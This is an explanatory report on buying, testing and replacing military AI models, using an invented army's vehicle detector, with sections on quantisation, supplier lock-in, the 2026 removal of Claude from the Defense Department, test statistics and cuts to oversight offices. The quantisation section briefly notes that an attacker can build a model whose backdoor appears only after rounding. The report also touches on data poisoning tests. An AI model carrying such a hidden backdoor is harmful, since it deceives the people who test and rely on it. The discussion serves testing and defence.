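sha256: 9f2c...          # shortened here
input:
  size: 1024 x 1024 pixels
  colour: red, green, blue, each 0 to 255
  ground_per_pixel: 5 to 15 cm
output:
  box: left, top, right, bottom, in pixels
  class: vehicle
  score: 0 to 1, report at 0.50 or above
hardware:
  processor: 8-core CPU, no graphics processor
  memory: 4 GB
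  speed: 2 images per second
use:
  intended: propose vehicles to a trained analyst
  not_tested: night, thermal cameras, ships
```

The lines on input and output, known as the schema, prevent errors that produce no warning. If the station sends the colours in the order blue, green, red, the model still runs and draws boxes, but it finds fewer vehicles. If the station reads the first two numbers of a box as its centre instead of its top left corner, every box is in the wrong place.

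After the usual checks of the hash, signature and approved list, the station compares the declared hardware and schema with its own. Finally, it runs the model on about 20 stored images and compares the boxes with the ones the developers got. This last check is the most valuable because it can reveal a fault that nobody thought to declare. If any check fails, the station keeps the version it has and reports why.

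### The interfaces Project Linchpin planned

If every supplier writes its own schema, a ground station needs new code for each one. Linchpin's architecture was meant to prevent this with common labelling protocols and application programming interfaces (APIs), which define how one program makes requests of another. Red Hat announced that its joint teams with the Army Research Laboratory would "aim to develop" open-source APIs. In November 2024, days before the planned first release, Michael Zizza, who handled Red Hat's Army account, told Breaking Defense that the work was in its "early stages". The teams were looking at architecture diagrams and an open API specification.

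Neither partner appears to have published the finished interfaces, and no Army program seems to have announced that it uses them. Sek Chai, whose company is a Linchpin supplier, told European Security & Defence that Linchpin's approach of separating AI from other software was already being adopted across the Army, but did not name a program.

Patel had not wanted the government to dictate standards to companies. A voluntary standard is easier for small companies to accept, but it gives a program manager little reason to turn down a product that ignores it. Incompatibility was still a problem in May 2026, when the Army, Palantir, RTX and other suppliers announced a series of events to connect their weapon and business systems. The U.S. Army's *Army and defense sector announce, 'Right to Integrate' hackathon sprint* acknowledges that systems from different manufacturers had struggled to work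 together, which left units with separate stores of information.

### Shrinking a model for a small device

Suppose the full detector is too slow for 12 of the invented army's 60 ground stations. Engineers can shrink it by removing weights that are close to zero (pruning), by training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation), or by storing its numbers less precisely (quantisation).

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Suppose all the weights lie between −1 and 1, and each takes up 32 bits. With 8 bits, a weight can have only 256 values, about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves it by at most 0.004. With 4 bits, it can have only 16 values, and rounding can move it by almost 0.07. A detector with 40 million weights shrinks from 160 megabytes to 40 with 8 bits, or 20 with 4 bits.

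The smaller file is also easier to deliver. A 160-megabyte file takes 83 minutes to send over a battlefield link that carries 256 kilobits per second, and a 40-megabyte file takes 21. A full 3-gigabyte container would take 26 hours, so the army should install the container in advance and send only the new model file.

The rounding errors are small, but they pass through dozens of layers of calculation and change the final scores. A clearly visible truck whose score drops from 0.97 to 0.95 is still detected, but a half-hidden truck might drop from 0.51 to 0.49, which is below the threshold, so it is no longer marked. The detector therefore tends to miss vehicles that it only just found before, which are often the ones an enemy has tried to hide.

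The conversion can also cause errors in particular conditions. The software estimates the range of values that will occur inside the model, usually from a few hundred sample images. If all of these show summer landscapes, bright snow may produce values outside that range, and the converted model will cut them off at the limit.

Image models often lose about a percentage point of accuracy or less at 8 bits and more at 4, but the loss varies with the design and the task. Bright and colleagues write that ONNX lets models move between suppliers' systems "without performance degradation", but they give no measurements. Changing only the format should indeed make little difference. Reducing the precision can make a larger one, and an average may not show where. The invented army might get these results:

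| Vehicles in the test | Full detector finds | Compact detector finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 large and clearly visible | 1,344 (96.0%) | 1,342 (95.9%) |
| 600 small or partly hidden | 492 (82.0%) | 462 (77.0%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,836 (91.8%) | 1,804 (90.2%) |

The compact detector passes the 90% requirement by four vehicles, although it has lost one in 20 of the small or hidden ones.

The army therefore has to test the converted file on the device that will run it. A test of the original gives little evidence of how the converted file will handle hidden vehicles at those 12 stations. The converted file also needs its own hash, signature and entry in the training records, since the original's no longer match. It needs its own backdoor scan too, because an attacker can design a model whose harmful behavior appears only after rounding.

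### How a buyer becomes dependent on a supplier

A supplier can deliver a model that runs perfectly but that the buyer cannot afford to replace. Economists call this lock-in. As an example of what it costs, Bright and colleagues cite the US Department of Agriculture, which paid $112 million more for Microsoft's office software than for Google's because switching would have cost even more. They describe four kinds of lock-in for AI, which could affect the invented army as follows:

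| Kind of lock-in | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Training and deployment depend on one company's cloud services | The ground station can request boxes only through the supplier's own API |
| Data | Datasets and the steps that prepare them are in one supplier's format | The army cannot export the labels of its 200,000 images without converting them |
| Model | The model depends on proprietary software or special chips | The detector is fast enough on only one make of processor |
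| Expertise | Staff know only one supplier's tools | Engineers need months of training before they can maintain a rival product |

Military conditions make all four worse. Secrecy limits how far programs can try alternatives or share experience, and security clearance requirements reduce the number of possible suppliers. Procurement takes two to five years, so an old choice can outlast the reasons for it. Commanders are reluctant to disturb a system that works. Users also learn a particular model's quirks and how far to trust it, and that knowledge does not carry over to a new one.

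Since November 2025, Hegseth's acquisition reforms have required contractors to keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a program. Bright and colleagues recommend supporting this with open formats, suitable contract rights, and adapters, which are small programs that translate each supplier's API into a common one. They also propose a quarterly exercise in which workloads are moved between suppliers. This may be their most useful suggestion, because having a second qualified supplier is weak evidence that a switch would work. Their case studies don't provide stronger evidence. For a series of Defense Department experiments that combined data from over 50 sources, they report availability above 99.5%, but not how long it took to replace a supplier or what it cost.

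A buyer also has to know how good a replacement needs to be. *Commoditizing AI/ML Models* (Fairfield, Hyde and McCormick, 2024) proposes that the Army own the surrounding software and buy models like spare parts. Its example is Griffin, an Army application that predicts when helicopter parts will fail. Griffin's modular design made it easier to add new models, but at first the developers could not tell what accuracy to ask for. A model that predicts 90% of failures is almost useless if the warning comes one flying hour ahead and the part is not in stock.

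Researchers at West Point built a simulation that uses a fleet's size and past failures to estimate how many aircraft would be ready to fly if the fleet used a given model. A unit that wants to raise readiness from 80% to 90% could use it to find the accuracy and warning time the model would need. The published example uses made-up maintenance data, and the framework does not yet account for the cost and storage of spare parts.

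### Keeping control outside the model

Some forms of dependence concern authority more than cost. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of how military decisions are made when commercial models contribute to them. This control covers which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles a task, when versions change, what the system refuses to do, what it records, and who gives final approval.

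They describe five ways a supplier can gain influence over these matters, even unintentionally. It can build restrictions into the model or its terms of service, change the model's behaviour through an update, or withdraw access. It can also be the only party able to see why the model refused a request. Finally, staff who use one product for years may come to regard its limits as normal.

Their remedy is a six-layer system in which the supplier provides only the model. For the invented detector, the first layer records which drone took a picture and how reliable the source is. In the second, the detector draws a box. The third, which the army owns, translates the box into a common format and determines whether the result is good enough or another model should analyse the picture. The fourth applies the army's own rules, such as requiring a second analyst near a town. The fifth prevents any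 action without approval from an authorised person, and the sixth records every step and allows a return to an earlier version.

The army could then change the detector without rewriting its rules or losing its logs. Wei and Shu also want the army to plan for having no model at all, for example by sending all pictures to analysts. They suggest asking, for every system, whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

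The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu deliberately leave out the internal methods of their design, so nobody can yet judge how well it works. If the common format has room only for a box and a score, the army loses any other information a better model offers, such as the type of vehicle. And if one contractor builds all the layers around the model, the army will depend on that contractor for the platform instead of depending on a supplier for the model.

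### Removing Claude from the Defense Department

The Defense Department had to replace Anthropic's Claude, a widely used model, in 2026. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic had become the first AI company to clear the department's requirements for classified networks in late 2024. Military staff used Claude mainly to search and summarise intelligence, partly through Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting.

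The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the department objected that a vendor restricting lawful uses would be inserting itself into the chain of command. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The department also argued that the uses Anthropic worried about were already prohibited.

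On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The department later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts. A memo of 6 March gave the armed forces and their contractors 180 days to remove the technology. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and allowed exemptions only for critical missions with no viable alternative. A nearly identical memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

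A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model was the easy part. But Maven contained prompts and automated workflows that its developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, and that some staff were delaying the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. Replacement models also needed security approval.

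Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a user may not know that an application depends on Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to find and report every use. A bill of materials that named each product's models and suppliers would have made those uses much easier to find.

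Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* reports that users inside the department estimated the whole job could take up to 18 months, but it went faster. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using the company's tools, a little over seven months after the first order.

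How well the replacements work is harder to judge. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and gave no measurements. The department does not appear to have published a comparison. The seven months came from a deadline that the customer had set and extended, whereas a supplier that went bankrupt or cut off access might leave no time.

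Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind its competitors. The department now uses several models. In March it also reportedly decided to make Maven a program of record (Semafor, *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system*, 2026). The department therefore depends less on any one model, but probably more on the platform that connects the models.

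The courts have disagreed about the ban. In August a federal judge in California found that it was unlawful retaliation and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a parallel case under a different law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the security label was a pretext and that the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C.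 Circuit to reconsider decision*).

### Two detectors with the same recall

Even a swap that goes smoothly can change what the system does. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Defense Department official, warned in Scientific American that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. A common interface can make this worse, because the screen looks the same after the change.

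Suppose the invented army replaces its detector with one from another supplier. The new model fits the schema, needs no change to the station's code, and finds 1,820 of the 2,000 test vehicles. So did the old one, and both therefore have a recall of 91%. The results by setting are very different:

| Setting | Vehicles | Old model finds | New model finds | Only the old model finds | Only the new model finds |
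|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 1,200 | 1,140 | 1,170 | 20 | 50 |
| Under trees or nets | 300 | 270 | 195 | 80 | 5 |
| In snow | 300 | 240 | 285 | 5 | 50 |
| At dusk | 200 | 170 | 170 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 120 | 120 |

The new model misses 120 vehicles that the old one found. Its recall under trees or nets is 65%, compared with 90% for the old model. Analysts have learned to search snowy pictures themselves and to trust the detector in woodland. Both habits are wrong after the swap. An enemy who notices the change can park under trees. Even at dusk, where the totals are equal, each model finds 15 vehicles that the other misses.

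The army could use the new model in snow and keep the old one in wooded areas. It could also run both and show the analyst every box from either. Together they find 1,940 vehicles, or 97%. But if each draws one false box per 25 images, the two together could draw up to two per 25, which exceeds the army's limit of one per 20. The stations' processors may also be too slow for two models.

A trial swap therefore needs to compare the two models on the same images and report results for each setting, with enough vehicles in each for the results to be meaningful. The army can then run the new model in the background for a few weeks while analysts keep using the old one. A person reviews every image on which the two disagree, and the analysts learn the new model's weaknesses before they have to rely on it.

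### Modules that work separately and fail together

Testing each model thoroughly is not enough if other software uses its output. Andrew Reddie, who founded a research lab on risk and security at the University of California, Berkeley, described Linchpin to European Security & Defence as a modular system in which each model passes its own tests before joining the rest. He said this design does not necessarily address failures caused by the integration itself.

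Suppose the ground station's tracking program ignores a vehicle unless the detector finds it in three consecutive video frames, which removes many false alarms. Two detectors each have a recall of 90% per frame. Detector A always finds the same 90% of vehicles and never finds the others. Detector B can find any vehicle but misses each one in a random 10% of frames.

With detector A, the tracker picks up 90% of the vehicles in any three frames. With detector B, it picks up only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, even though both detectors meet the requirement and the tracker works as designed. If the tracker needed only one detection in three frames, detector B would be much better, at 99.9% against 90%. Neither the schema nor a separate test of each part would reveal these differences.

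The army would find the problem only by running recorded video through the whole chain, from the drone's picture to the analyst's screen, and counting the vehicles that appear there. It would have to repeat this test whenever it changed the detector, the tracker or the settings that connect them. This adds work to every swap, so an army with many replaceable parts will be tempted to skip the test unless it is automated.

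## Testing a model and deciding whether to field it

Running recorded video through a whole ground station shows whether its parts work together. An army needs other tests to find out whether analysts will trust the detector's bounding boxes too much at the end of a long shift, and how well the detector finds an enemy who is trying to hide. Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

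### Four levels of testing

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office divides AI testing into four kinds: the model alone, the model inside its system, the system with its operators, and the system on a realistic mission. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises this framework for government test teams. The department's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024, sets rules for the most realistic tests.

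Both appear to be current. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no newer guide to testing AI as of April 2026, but it may be incomplete, because it omits a guidebook on autonomous systems that the Department of Defense (2025) issued in September 2025.

For the invented vehicle detector, the four levels could look like this:

| Level | Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
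|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Run the file on labelled images | Recall and false boxes on those images | Faults outside the file, such as a camera that sends colours in the wrong order |
| Model inside its system | Feed drone video through a ground station | Bad connections, slow processing and damage from compression | How people respond to the boxes |
| System with operators | Have ordinary analysts work a full shift | Overload, misplaced trust and confusing screens | How an enemy responds |
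| Operational trial | Fly drones over a force that moves and hides | Whether a unit finds more vehicles than it would without the detector | Conditions that did not occur in the trial |

The manual distinguishes four sets of data for developing and testing a model. Developers fit the model to the training data and use the validation data to adjust its settings. Developers and testers share a set of test data so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers keep the independent test data to themselves. It contains no images from the other sets and must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

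Developers who can see a test's results can choose a model that suits that test. Suppose a supplier builds 20 versions of the detector, each with a true recall of 90%, and tests them all on the same 2,000 vehicles. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 91.3% by luck. The supplier could honestly report that score, but the model would find only 90% of new vehicles.

To test the model inside its system, CDAO recommends adding one component at a time and testing after each step, so that testers can tell whether a failure in the station comes from the detector, the video decoder or the map display. Testers check whether the system does its job, keeps doing it, resists attack, runs on the intended equipment and exchanges data correctly.

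The third level concerns people. CDAO lists 13 things to examine, including workload, training and whether users know the system's limits. One is calibrated trust, which means people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. Testers should choose typical users rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. CDAO found no ready-made way to measure two of the 13: whether a model's explanations help its users, and whether unexpected behaviour emerges when people and machines interact.

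A good detector can still be part of a mediocre team. Suppose it finds 91% of vehicles, analysts accept 95% of its correct boxes, and they spot 20% of the vehicles it missed. The team then finds:

0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.88

Analysts using the detector have a detection rate of 88%, below the 90% requirement that the detector meets alone. If the same analysts detect only 75% without it, the detector is still a large improvement, so testers need to measure the analysts' performance with and without the detector.

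Operational trials test whether a system is useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications. The watchdog group POGO draws this distinction in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. Suppose the invented army's drones take 20,000 images a day over an area with 100 vehicles. The detector finds 91 of them, but at its permitted rate of one false box per 20 images, it also draws 1,000 false boxes. Only one box in 12 contains a vehicle, so analysts may start to dismiss boxes without looking closely. A laboratory test in which most images contained vehicles would not have revealed this problem.

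Such trials are expensive, and AI makes them more so. The guidebook explains that testers can often predict how ordinary equipment will perform from a few test points, but a model may behave differently after a small change in its input. Simulations could fill some gaps, but CDAO did not consider them ready for realistic testing of AI. The guidebook suggests fielding a system in phases, for example by starting with a few selected users.

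Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do. The manual also requires this testing to include data poisoning and attempts to deceive or copy the model. Courtney argues that attacks should be a mandatory part of testing the model itself, which would find weaknesses earlier, when they are cheaper to fix.

### MLTE: agreeing on requirements before testing

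Teams often discover late in a project that they never agreed on what the model had to do. Typically, the model is accurate enough but too slow for the system that needs it. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process to prevent this, called Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, or MLTE (pronounced "melt"). The researchers came from the Army's AI Integration Center, the Army Cyber Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, including its Software Engineering Institute.

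In MLTE, the developers first negotiate with the people who will own or use the system to choose a measure of accuracy and a baseline the model has to beat. The developers then train and test the model repeatedly until it does. At a second negotiation, both sides add requirements that depend on the surrounding system, such as robustness and use of computing resources. The developers test the model against these, and software compiles the results into a report.

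The second negotiation is useful because developers rarely know at the start how accurate a model can be. It also lets the system's owners mention facts the developers could not have guessed, such as the age of the processors in the ground stations.

A free software library records each part of the agreement. A "property" is a quality that the model must have, a "measurement" produces evidence about it, and a "validator" checks whether the result is acceptable. For the compact version of the invented detector, the record could include:

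| Property | Measurement | Validator |
|---|---|---|
| Finds vehicles | Recall on 2,000 vehicles | At least 90% |
| Works in snow | Recall on the snow images alone | At least 90% |
| Is fast enough | Images per second on a station's own processor | At least 2 |
| Fits in memory | Highest memory use during an hour of video | No more than 4 GB |

Agreeing on the limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The library stores the results with the requirements, so a later team can see why its predecessors accepted the model.

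There was little evidence that MLTE helps when the paper came out. Maffey and colleagues had not yet completed an empirical evaluation, and they described their software as the beginnings of a toolkit. They cite earlier research on failed communication in machine-learning projects, which supports their account of the problem more than their solution. A fair trial would give similar projects to teams with and without MLTE and count the requirements that each team discovered only when it tried to install the model.

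MLTE also leaves the choice of limits to the team. The example code in the paper accepts a model if its accuracy is above 0.85, regardless of how many images it was tested on. A model that scored 0.90 on ten images would pass, although such a small test is very weak evidence.

### How many targets a test needs

Testers can judge a score by calculating how often a detector that is not good enough would do as well by luck. Suppose the detector's true recall is exactly 90% and the test vehicles are independent. The chance that it finds all of 28 vehicles is 0.9^28, or 5.2%. For 29 vehicles, the chance is 4.7%. A perfect score on 29 vehicles therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 90%.

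The general formula, with the result rounded up, is:

vehicles needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(required recall)

The number rises about tenfold each time the permitted share of misses falls tenfold. The last column assumes that a test range can arrange ten independent encounters a day:

| Recall to show | Vehicles needed with no misses | With one miss | Days on the range with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
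| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 3 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 30 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 300 |

An army can therefore rarely show 99.9% recall in live trials. If it needs recall that high, it has to rely partly on recorded or simulated data, or add safeguards so that a single miss does less harm.

A 29-vehicle test that allows no misses is cheap, but most good detectors would fail it. A detector with a true recall of 95% would find all 29 vehicles only 23% of the time, and one with a recall of 92% only 9%. A larger test can allow some misses, so it is fairer to the supplier and more informative for the army.

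The invented army's contract requires a detector to find at least 1,800 of 2,000 vehicles. A detector with a true recall of 89.5% would do so about one time in four. To show recall above 90% with 95% confidence, a detector has to find at least 1,823, which one with a true recall of 92% would do more than nine times in ten. The full detector found 1,836 and meets this stricter standard, but the compact one found 1,804 and does not.

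The army cannot fairly impose the higher number after the supplier has signed. The contract should therefore state the confidence level and the size of the test as well as the required recall.

### Why video frames are not independent

A drone that films a truck for ten seconds at 30 frames per second produces 300 nearly identical pictures. A detector that finds the truck in the first frame will probably find it in the next 299 too, so finding it in all 300 should not count as passing the 299-vehicle test.

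Statisticians can estimate how many independent observations a set of related frames is worth:

effective number = total frames ÷ (1 + (frames per vehicle − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if a detector's success in one frame does not help predict its success in another, and 1 if the result is always the same for a given vehicle. If a test has 100 frames of each of 20 trucks and the correlation is 0.9, the 2,000 frames provide about as much information as 22 independent observations, which is too few even for the 29-vehicle test.

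Test results for different vehicles can also be related. Twenty trucks in one convoy share the same road, weather and camera, so a patch of fog could hide them all. Testers should spread the vehicles over many places, days and flights, and count each encounter once. They should still use video to test the tracking software.

### Results by weather, terrain and target

An overall recall figure applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles in clear weather and 60% in snow. If a tenth of the test vehicles are in snow, its overall recall is 91.5%, and it passes. In a winter campaign where half the vehicles are in snow, the same detector would find 77.5% of them.

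Breaking down the results by condition takes far more vehicles. Four kinds of weather, three of terrain and four of target make 48 combinations. Showing recall above 90% in each would take at least 1,392 vehicles, and the detector could not miss one. With so many separate tests, a detector whose true recall was exactly 90% everywhere would still pass in about two combinations by luck.

Testers can reduce the work by testing pairs of conditions. With these numbers, 16 well-chosen combinations can include every pairing of weather with terrain, weather with target and terrain with target. These tests would reveal that the detector has trouble with armoured vehicles in snow. They could miss a problem that appears only with armoured vehicles in snowy woodland, so testers should add any combination that the army particularly expects to meet. The guidebook also suggests concentrating on conditions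 that are rare in the training data.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

No test removes all the risk, so someone with authority has to accept what is left. Testers report what they found but do not make that decision. Under the Defense Department's long-standing system-safety rules, a program manager can accept low and medium risks, a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the service's acquisition chief accepts high ones. A representative of the users has to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

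Suppose the full detector's 1,836 successes break down as follows. The last column gives the lowest recall that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

| Condition | Vehicles | Found | Measured recall | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, open ground | 1,300 | 1,235 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| Under trees or nets | 400 | 325 | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Snow | 270 | 246 | 91.1% | 87.7% |
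| Dusk | 30 | 30 | 100% | 90.5% |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,836 | 91.8% | 90.7% |

The total meets the requirement, but an official who saw only that row would approve a detector that misses almost one in five vehicles under trees or nets. The measured recall in snow is above 90%, but the true figure could be lower, and the army would need about 2,000 vehicles in snow to confirm that it is above 90% if the measured recall stayed the same. The dusk result looks excellent, but it would be nearly worthless if all 30 vehicles had been in one convoy on one evening.

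The official could approve the detector for open ground, require analysts to search wooded areas themselves, and allow its use in snow only while the army collects more data. The official should write these limits and the exact version tested into the approval, and set a date for it to expire. A commander must still decide whether the detector suits a particular operation, and may decide against using it if they expect the enemy to hide in forests.

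### Security accreditation and Project Gatekeeper

A model that detects enough vehicles also needs an authority to operate. The official who grants it accepts the security risk to the military network and the information on it, based on evidence about matters such as software flaws, access controls and the ability to recover from an attack. The official can learn little from this evidence about how many trucks the detector misses in snow, so the army needs approval for both security and detection performance.

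The Department of War (the Defense Department's other name since late 2025) brought security testing closer to the rest of development with its manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect on 25 February. According to Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026), programs must test, from early research until after fielding, how well a system can prevent, detect, analyse and recover from cyberattacks. The results inform decisions on whether to allow the system on a network, temporarily for testing or for regular use.

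Approval is harder for the Army because it uses many different computing environments. Courtney explains that approval for its office network does not cover a disconnected device in the field, so each setting needs a separate assessment. The hypothetical detector could need one approval for the cloud system that trains it and another for the ground stations.

Since October 2026, Project Gatekeeper has let vendors begin these checks before they compete for a contract. The Army's software platform runs their code in isolated containers, away from operational data. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to be able to log in, submit code and get a "green check mark" within minutes.

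At launch, only vendors with a Defense Department identity card could use Gatekeeper. Mitchell reports that the Army plans to admit others through Login.gov, the government's public sign-in service. The Army also plans to add leading commercial AI models to combine the security reports and help decide which flaws to fix first.

It is too early to know how much time Gatekeeper will save. It should save the most on ordinary software faults, which a vendor can fix the same day instead of learning about them months later. But a code check cannot reveal wrong labels or a backdoor in a model's weights.

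### The January 2026 strategy and its case for speed

Gatekeeper fits a wider push to field AI faster. A strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 aims to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth, who signed it, called for an "AI-first" force and started seven projects, ranging from battle-management agents to chatbots for office staff. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now face a funding review.

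The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth named testing and authority to operate among the areas where barriers now count as "operational risks".

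Delaying a better model can also do harm. Suppose a unit's present detector finds 80% of vehicles and a new one finds 91%. If the unit encounters 1,000 enemy vehicles a month, a six-month delay in fielding the new detector means 660 more missed vehicles. Approvers who consider only the harm from a bad new model will overlook those misses.

But the calculation assumes that the new model finds 91%, which the army can know only by testing it properly. If the model's recall in the theatre is 75%, fielding it quickly makes things worse. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to cut idle waiting, duplicate paperwork and repeated approvals, but a poor reason to cut the tests that show whether the new model is better.

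The memorandum does not abolish those tests, and the board cannot waive operational testing of major programs because the law requires it. But the details that make a test informative, such as keeping the independent data from developers, are in a department manual, and the board could probably waive them. The manual as issued also excludes generative AI, because the methods for testing it were not mature. The strategy's goal is to have commercial models in use within 30 days of release, and most of these are generative, so the manual's procedures do not cover them.

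In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required a team from across the department to develop common standards for assessing AI models, including their performance, testing and security. Courtney notes that the resulting framework is not due until June 2027, too late for the seven projects already under way.

An army can test a new model quickly if it has already collected and labelled good test images, which is the slow part. The compact detector processes two images per second, so a test on 2,000 images takes about 17 minutes. The army would have to add new images regularly and keep them secret, or suppliers would gradually learn to pass the test. Trials with analysts and live drones would still take days or weeks, but the army could begin them with a few units while others kept the old model.

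### Cuts to independent testing since 2025

Someone also has to check that the services test their systems honestly. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office wrote the 2024 manual, does this. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in tests. It reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, and is independent of the services that buy the weapons.

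On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by saying that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order reduced the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

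The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures show a partial recovery in staff:

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs under the office's oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

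The changes simplified some processes, but staff told GAO that they now had more programs to oversee, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. Most of this evidence comes from the office's own employees, who have an interest in its size, and it points to a higher risk, not a known failure. Still, the office has lost half its civilian posts and can hardly examine each program as closely as before.

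Critics in Congress want the cuts reversed. An August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), on behalf of members of both armed services committees, puts the original number of civilian posts higher, at 126. It also warns that the services might use a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding to avoid some operational tests. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route. The letter adds that by 31 July the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn which weapons had problems.

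Hegseth estimated in his memorandum that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The lawmakers asked for the analysis behind that figure, and said the department had not justified the cuts or provided a congressionally required study of their effects. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

### The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 findings

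CDAO, the office responsible for the department's AI safeguards, is short of people too. It runs "Responsible AI", the department's program for making AI safe and trustworthy, and its tasks include promoting rigorous testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026, examines the program. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and they thought the true number was probably higher.

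At that time, CDAO's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The services and agencies are responsible for their own systems, so the division does not test all 378 itself, but they depend on it for guidance, tools and coordination. A council meant to share solutions among them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during those months.

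CDAO also has less independence than it used to. Until August 2025 its head reported directly to the deputy secretary, but the office now belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering. The January strategy also made the under secretary responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, so the same official oversees both the safeguards and the effort to remove obstacles. This could lead to better rules, since that official sees the harm from both delay and failure, but it also makes it easier to give up a safeguard to meet a deadline.

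GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter defining its duties and meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

The auditors also asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI system each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the report, the Marine Corps could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models.

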